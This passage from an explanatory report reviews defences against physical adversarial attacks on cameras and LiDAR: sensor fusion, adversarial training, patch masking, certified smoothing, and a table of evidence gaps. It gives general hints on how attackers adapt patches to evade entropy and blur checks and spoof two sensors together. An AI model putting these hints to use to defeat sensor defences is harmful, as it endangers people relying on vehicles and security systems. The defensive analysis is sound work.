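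How much a second sensor helps depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attack on the gate camera cuts its chance of detecting a truck to 10 per cent, while a thermal imager still has a 90 per cent chance. In a separate attack, somebody projects a picture of a truck, which the camera accepts as real 90 per cent of the time and the thermal imager 1 per cent of the time. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

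| Rule for raising an alarm | Hidden truck found | Projected truck accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 10% | 90% |
| Either sensor is enough | 91% | 90% |
| Both sensors must agree | 9% | 1% |

Each rule works against only one of the two attacks, the hidden truck or the projected one. Sending a guard to check every disagreement at the gate would deal with both. A car in traffic doesn't have that option, and braking at every disagreement would itself cause accidents.

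Many driving systems let a model weigh the sensor data instead of applying a simple rule. In early fusion, the model receives raw or lightly processed data from all the sensors together. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system then matches the results. Either way, the outcome of an attack depends on how much weight the model or the matching rule gives to the attacked sensor.

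Khan and colleagues argue that researchers trust combined sensors as a defence without testing them. Only 7 of the 48 studies they reviewed tested attacks on combined sensors, and some of those attacks misled the whole system by manipulating a single sensor. Sixteen studies proposed defences based on several sensors, often without checking whether they would stop the attack being studied. The review also cites a 2024 study in which specially made objects interfered with a car's camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

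Their own demonstration is weaker evidence because it took place entirely in data files. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a street photograph and added a matching cluster of points to the LiDAR data for the same spot. The model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 for a real car in the scene. On a road, the attacker would have to synchronise an infrared projection and false LiDAR pulses to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, and get the projection past the camera's infrared filter.

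The demonstration also doesn't show that the model compared the two sensors. The researchers used PointPillars, which their own review describes as a LiDAR-only detector, and they don't report testing the false points or the false picture alone. The false LiDAR points may have produced the result by themselves. The researchers' broader complaint still stands, because a defence that nobody has attacked hasn't been shown to work.

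### Training on attacked images

Developers can also make the model itself harder to mislead. In adversarial training, a program attacks the model while it is learning, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. The training looks for the settings θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of max over p in P of L( f(x with p; θ), y )

where x is a picture, y the right answer, p a patch, P the set of patches that the program may use, f the model and L its error. For each picture, the program searches P for the patch that does the most harm, and then adjusts the model to reduce that harm.

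The search makes training much slower. If it takes 20 steps for every picture, training that used to last one day lasts about three weeks. According to Wei and colleagues, the method takes a lot of computation for large models and gives poor results for small ones. One remedy is to train a large model this way and then train a small one to imitate it.

The other weakness is that the model learns to resist only the kinds of patch in the set P. Early versions put the patch in a fixed position, which wasn't enough to stop attackers who searched for the best position. Training on a single kind of patch also left models open to other kinds, so later methods vary the patch's content as well as its position. A detector retrained on striped trucks likewise learns to resist only that kind of disguise.

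The model may also get worse at ordinary pictures. This kind of training discourages it from using clues an attacker can easily change, such as colour, but those clues often help when nobody is attacking.

A small loss of accuracy on clean images can outweigh the benefit of a defence. Suppose 30,000 ordinary trucks and one disguised truck pass a gate every month. A defence raises the chance of detecting the disguised truck from 10 to 90 per cent, but lowers detection of ordinary trucks from 95 to 93 per cent. On average, the system detects 0.8 more disguised trucks a month and misses 600 more ordinary ones. That may be worthwhile at a weapons depot but not at a supermarket warehouse. A success rate against attacks is therefore of little use to an operator without the accuracy on clean images.

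### Finding and masking a patch

A program can search each picture for suspicious patches and cover them before the detector receives it, which leaves the model unchanged. The search relies on the features that make patches conspicuous to people. Jedi, for example, measures entropy, which is high where pixel values are varied and hard to predict. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for an area with a single grey value to 8 bits for one in which all 256 grey values are equally common. Another method, PAD, looks for areas that don't match their surroundings and then traces their outlines. DIFFender adds noise to the picture and uses an image generator to remove it. The generator restores patches differently from ordinary areas, which reveals where the patches are.

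The program can then paint over the patch in a plain colour or use a generator to fill the gap. The generated fill looks better but is a guess. If the patch covers most of a person, the generator may fill the space with pavement.

Masking works best against a patch that covers a small part of an object, like the cardboard square that Thys's team held in front of the body. It works much less well against patterned clothing, because a mask over the whole outfit also hides the person. A system could raise an alarm whenever it finds a large suspicious area, but advertising, high-visibility vests and road signs also have strong contrasts and could cause false alarms.

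Wei and colleagues list 31 representative defences against patches from 2018 to 2024, most of them based on training, masking or smoothing. Only nine were tested physically, and the rest were tested on image files alone. Testing only on files is partly defensible because a patch is usually stronger in a file than in print, but shadows and blur can also make a printed patch harder for the defence to find.

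### Guarantees for patches up to a stated size

Most of these defences are empirical, meaning they worked against the attacks somebody tried. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for a given picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is.

One defence, derandomised smoothing, uses many copies of a picture, each with most of the image masked. For a picture 100 pixels wide, a program might make 100 copies, each showing only a vertical strip 10 pixels wide. Each strip starts one pixel to the right of the last, and strips that pass the right edge wrap around to the left. A model identifies what is in each strip, and the most common answer becomes the final one.

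A patch can affect only the strips that include part of it. If the patch is m pixels wide and the strips are b pixels wide, their number is at most

Δ = m + b − 1

A patch 16 pixels wide therefore overlaps at most 25 strips. In the worst case, it changes all 25 votes from "truck" to "empty road".

| Votes without a patch (truck to road) | Width of patch | Strips affected | Worst case (truck to road) | Guaranteed? |
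|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 16 pixels | 25 | 55 to 45 | Yes |
| 70 to 30 | 16 pixels | 25 | 45 to 55 | No |
| 80 to 20 | 26 pixels | 35 | 45 to 55 | No |

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the patch or how well it survived printing, because it assumes the worst possible answer from every affected strip.

The method behind this guarantee can miss a truck even in a picture nobody has attacked. If the truck in the example is far away and only 30 pixels wide, it appears in just 39 of the 100 strips. The other 61 show an empty road, so the truck loses the vote. Wider strips would help, but a patch would then reach more of them. The program also has to run the model 100 times for every picture.

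This is one reason certified defences suit pictures in which a single object fills the frame. Wei and colleagues list 12 of them. Ten only classify images, one also covers traffic signs, and one labels every pixel. None covers detecting people or vehicles in a wide scene, and all 12 have been tested only on image files.

The guarantee also applies only to changes within a patch of the stated size. Clothing that covers a whole body can easily exceed that size, and a lamp that changes the camera's exposure alters every pixel.

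### Attackers who know the defence

Tests of a new defence often use patches from earlier papers, which weren't designed to evade it. An attacker who knows the defence can account for it when computing a new patch. If the defence detects high entropy, the attacker can add a penalty for entropy to the calculation, which favours smoother patches. If it blurs fine detail, the attacker can use coarser shapes, which a printed pattern needs anyway. In the LiDAR experiments by Sato's team, pulse fingerprinting protected two sensors well against ordinary flooding but not against flooding adapted to the defence.

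A defence can be worth having even if attackers adapt to it, because adapting can weaken their attacks. The natural-looking patches made by Lin's team were weaker than Thys's garish one. An attacker who has to pass an entropy check as well as fool the detector will probably also end up with a weaker patch, because there are fewer patterns to choose from. Using several different checks narrows the choice further, although each adds false alarms and takes time.

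Research on defences is also uneven. Wei and colleagues found that it deals mainly with patches, and that there is too little research on defending against attacks with light or 3D-printed objects for a systematic review. The table shows the largest gaps.

| Defence | Dazzle | False signals | Disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed filter | Stops lasers in its own bands | Stops infrared light if the camera can do without it | No effect |
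| Active filter | Worked against continuous lasers in field trials; too slow for single pulses | Evidence lacking | No effect |
| Self-activating limiter | Prevents some damage, but usually not dazzle | No effect at ordinary brightness | No effect |
| Blindness check and safe state | Caught 89% of attacked samples on a model car, with many false alarms; evidence lacking for the safe state | Evidence lacking; a usable picture may pass the check | No effect, because the picture is sound |
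| Rejecting an odd exposure | Worked against pulsed light in simulation | Evidence lacking | No effect |
| Random LiDAR pulse timing | No effect | Prevents chosen shapes, but not flooding | No effect |
| Different sensors combined | Helps if one sensor doesn't respond to the light | Helps unless the false signals match; little testing | Helps against paint; some objects misled three kinds of sensor |
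| Training on attacked images | Cannot restore saturated pixels; retraining helped with flashing lights | Evidence lacking | Helps against the kinds of pattern used in training |
| Patch detection and masking | Cannot restore saturated pixels | Evidence lacking, apart from a detector for infrared patches on signs | Helps against small patches; unsuited to whole outfits |
| Certified defence | No guarantee | No guarantee if the light reaches beyond the stated area | Guarantee up to a stated size; evidence lacking outside image files |
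| Human review | Usually obvious, if the picture reaches a person | Depends on the signal and the time available | Usually obvious, unless the disguise imitates something harmless |
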